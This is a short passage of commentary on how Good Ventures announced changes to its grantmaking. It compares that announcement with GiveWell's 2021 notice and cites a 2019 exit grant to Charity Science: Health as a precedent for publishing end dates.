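The score rates the announcement, not how Good Ventures treated its grantees. Neither text mentioned, for example, that the Wild Animal Initiative was due to receive the rest of its three-year grant. GiveWell's 2021 notice would score much higher, but GiveWell had an easier task because its list of charities was already public and it had no disagreement with any of them.

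Moskovitz's worry about attack surface explains some of the low marks better than others. If Good Ventures had published a rule that excluded whole organisations, it would have had to defend it. But it could have given end dates for funding, or promised to post changes on one page, without giving its reasons. It had published such dates before. In December 2019 it paid a final $214,425 to Charity Science: Health, a charity that GiveWell had decided that May to stop supporting. Good Ventures' *Charity Science Health — Exit Grant* gives the amount, the month of GiveWell's decision and the month the money would run out.
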